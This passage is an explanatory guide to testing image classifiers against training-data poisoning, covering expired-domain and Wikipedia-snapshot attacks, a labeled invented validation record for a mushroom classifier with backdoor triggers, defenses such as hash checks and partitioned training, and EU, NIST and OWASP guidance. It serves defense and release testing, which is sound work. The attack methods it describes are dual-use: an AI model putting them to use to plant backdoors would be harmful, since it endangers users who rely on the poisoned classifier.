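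They looked up which domains had expired and how much it would cost to buy them. An attacker could control at least 0.01% of each collection for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 41,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61% in the paper's detailed results, although its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%. The 0.61% is for FaceScrub, an older collection of about 100,000 face photographs, and amounts to about 600 images. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 images to plant a trigger in a face-recognition model.

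An attacker who buys a domain hosting some of a dataset's images can't edit their captions, but he can create false labels by replacing images whose captions already contain the label he wants. A developer who uses such a dataset should therefore simulate changed-label attacks as well as clean-label ones, unless someone checks the downloaded images against their captions.

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M, without altering anything on the web. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong class 60% of the time, though this is a rough estimate because it comes from one trained model and ten target classes. The researchers also searched two of the collections for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

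Six of the collections have since published hashes of their images, and the most widely used download tool can now check them, but the check is optional. Three collections released after the paper first appeared have no hashes. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends checking hashes at download and discarding any image that doesn't match.

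Hash checks can discard a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Most of the other 1.8 million may have changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, but a hash check would discard them all. Hashes that ignore small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass them. Neither kind of hash helps if the picture was already poisoned when the collectors first saw it.

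A developer can make a similar estimate for her own web images. She counts how many come from each domain and checks which domains have expired or changed hands since the collectors compiled the list. If 120 of her images come from expired domains that one person could buy, she should simulate attacks with at least 120 poisoned images. If she downloaded the images years ago and kept them in secure storage, someone who buys the domains today can't affect her copy.

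Carlini and colleagues also describe attacks on scheduled copies of pages that anyone can edit. An attacker who changes a Wikipedia article just before the site makes its regular copy can get the change into that copy, even if an editor removes it minutes later. They estimate that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. The remedy is to hold new material while moderators review it. In their data, extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A company that collects user photographs could likewise wait some days before adding them to the training set.

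### An invented validation record

The following record for the mushroom classifier is invented, including all its results.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Error to test | The model classifies a marked photograph of the poisonous species as the edible one |
| Training data | 50,000 images from the three sources above |
| Attack A | The contractor's employee stamps a yellow square on poisonous mushrooms and labels them edible |
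| Attack B | An app user adds a *Narcissus* trigger to correctly labeled photographs of the edible species |
| Budgets | 0, 5, 50 and 500 images (0%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the training set) |
| Trainings | 5 without poison and 5 for each attack at each higher budget, 35 in total |
| Limit, set before the first run | At any budget within one person's reach, the worst training may exceed the control average by at most 5 percentage points |

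The developer tests every model on 1,000 photographs of the poisonous species with the relevant mark added. Each cell for the attacks gives the average success rate, then the highest from any of the five trainings:

| Poisoned images | Attack A | Attack B | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 2%, 3% | 4%, 5% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 3%, 4% | 4%, 6% | 94.1% |
| 50 | 31%, 58% | 6%, 8% | 94.0% |
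| 500 | 87%, 91% | 46%, 63% | 93.9% |

The control models react slightly more to the *Narcissus* trigger than to the yellow square, so the limit is 7% for attack A and 9% for attack B. Attack B stays within its limit at 50 images, the most that one user can upload. Attack A exceeds its limit at both 50 and 500 images, and the contractor's employee can reach 500. The company therefore can't release the model under its present procedures, according to the rule it set in advance.

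The high success rates at 500 images also confirm that the code for both attacks works.

The company decides to have a mycologist check every label from the contractor. To test this safeguard, it mixes 300 false labels into ordinary batches without telling her, and she finds them all. By the rule of thumb for zero failures, she could still be missing up to 1% of false labels, so about five of an employee's 500 might get through. The row for five images now applies to attack A, and its result is within the limit.

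Five successful trainings are weak evidence for a release, since up to 45% of trainings could exceed the limit even if none of those five did. The developer therefore trains 25 more models with five poisoned images. If all 25 pass, that figure falls to about 10%.

Before release, the mycologist still has to recheck the 7,000 labels the contractor delivered earlier, because someone may already have planted a stamp. The company then has to train the release version on the corrected data, and it can also inspect that version for hidden triggers. The record should name the person who accepted the remaining risk from attack B, which would work if one attacker used ten accounts.

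Setting the limit requires a judgment about harm. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends so much on the application. A shop that sorts pictures of shoes could tolerate a far higher attack success rate than a company whose users may eat what the classifier labels edible. But the limit can't be smaller than the ordinary variation between unpoisoned control models. If those models range from 1% to 3%, a limit of half a percentage point would often block a release by chance.

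The record should also list the events that make its results out of date. A new supplier, a higher upload cap or a new labeling contractor changes what an attacker can do. A different network, new pretrained weights, a much larger training set, or changes to cropping, resizing or training settings can change what the model learns. The list should also include the publication of a stronger attack that fits the developer's threat assumptions. A clinic can't run dozens of training runs before every weekly update, but it can repeat the simulation after any of these events and at fixed intervals in between.

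### Data controls, defenses and withheld releases

Data controls are the best response when an attack works only because one person can change too many images or labels. The yellow-square attack is one example, because a second reviewer can see that a poisonous mushroom is mislabeled. Other controls include smaller batches for each employee and a cap on each supplier's contribution. The joint guidance from IC3 recommends digitally signing a data set on arrival and storing later changes, such as resized copies, as new entries. If the stored data fail a check before training, the developer should stop and audit them.

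A log of where each image came from also helps after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the training images responsible. The company can then use the log to look for other images from the same supplier.

Reviewing labels does little against a clean-label attack. Suppose attack B had succeeded with only 20 uploads. The company could lower the cap to ten, but that wouldn't help if attackers can easily open more accounts. If the company can't give up public uploads, it needs a defense in the training process. The developer then has to repeat the whole experiment with the defense, including the training runs without poison, and set a second limit on how much the defense may reduce accuracy.

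Some defenses come with a guarantee that a tester can compare directly with the number of images an attacker could add. Vassilev and colleagues list several of these certified defenses, including Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training images among many networks and lets them vote. Suppose 50 networks each train on a separate 1,000 images, and 40 classify a photograph as poisonous while ten classify it as edible. Each added image reaches only one network, so an attacker would have to add at least 15 images to produce a tie. But each network learns from 1,000 images instead of 50,000, so accuracy will probably fall.

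The company should withhold the model if an attacker could get enough images past the controls for an attack to work, and every defense that stops the attack makes the classifier too inaccurate. It should also withhold the model if the simulation or a later inspection finds signs of real tampering, at least until it has found the affected images and retrained the model. A more limited release is sometimes possible. For example, a hospital might use an X-ray classifier to decide which images a specialist reads first, if the specialist reads all of them within a safe time. A backdoor could still delay a diagnosis, so the hospital would need to account for that delay when setting the time limit.

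If the watermark already makes the control model misclassify images too often, stricter data controls and poisoning defenses are unlikely to help. The developer has to correct that weakness and retrain the model before deciding whether to release it.

### What official texts ask for

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for simulated poisoning tests. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorized outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning. The article does not require a simulated attack or set a maximum attack success rate, but a simulation is one way for a provider to show that its measures work. The Act also requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to include signed and dated test reports, which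 could include a record like the one above.

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the text of Article 15. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

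A system already on the market when the rules start applying to it generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Someone would have to decide whether a series of weekly updates to the clinic's X-ray classifier amounts to such a change. The European Union also attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which could eventually specify how to test for poisoning.

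Many image classifiers will remain outside Article 15. A mushroom-identification app would probably not count as high-risk, even if its errors were dangerous. Under the amendments, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. A steel mill's classifier that only grades surface finish would therefore probably be exempt, but one whose failure could endanger people would still be a safety component. The amendments also moved machinery to a list of products to which Article 15 does not apply directly. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, and meets that law's conditions, it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

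The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2 E2025) covers poisoning attacks that degrade the whole model, attacks on chosen images, and backdoors. It describes possible defenses against each and explains their limits. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and it does not require or specifically recommend simulating an attack before release.

The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, recommends testing for poisoned training sets. The guide is also voluntary, and OWASP classes it as an incubator project. Srivastava writes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that version 1.0 came out in November 2025 and that one of its purposes is to determine whether training data has been poisoned. A simulated attack instead tests how vulnerable a classifier is to poisoning.

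A separate OWASP project goes a little further for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. OWASP's *Development-time threats* page lists adversarial testing before deployment as one safeguard against backdoors in these agents. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is also voluntary, names data poisoning as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

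NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, which built Dioptra, may publish more detailed instructions. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page describes plans for practical guidance that uses a test platform like Dioptra to help manage AI risks.
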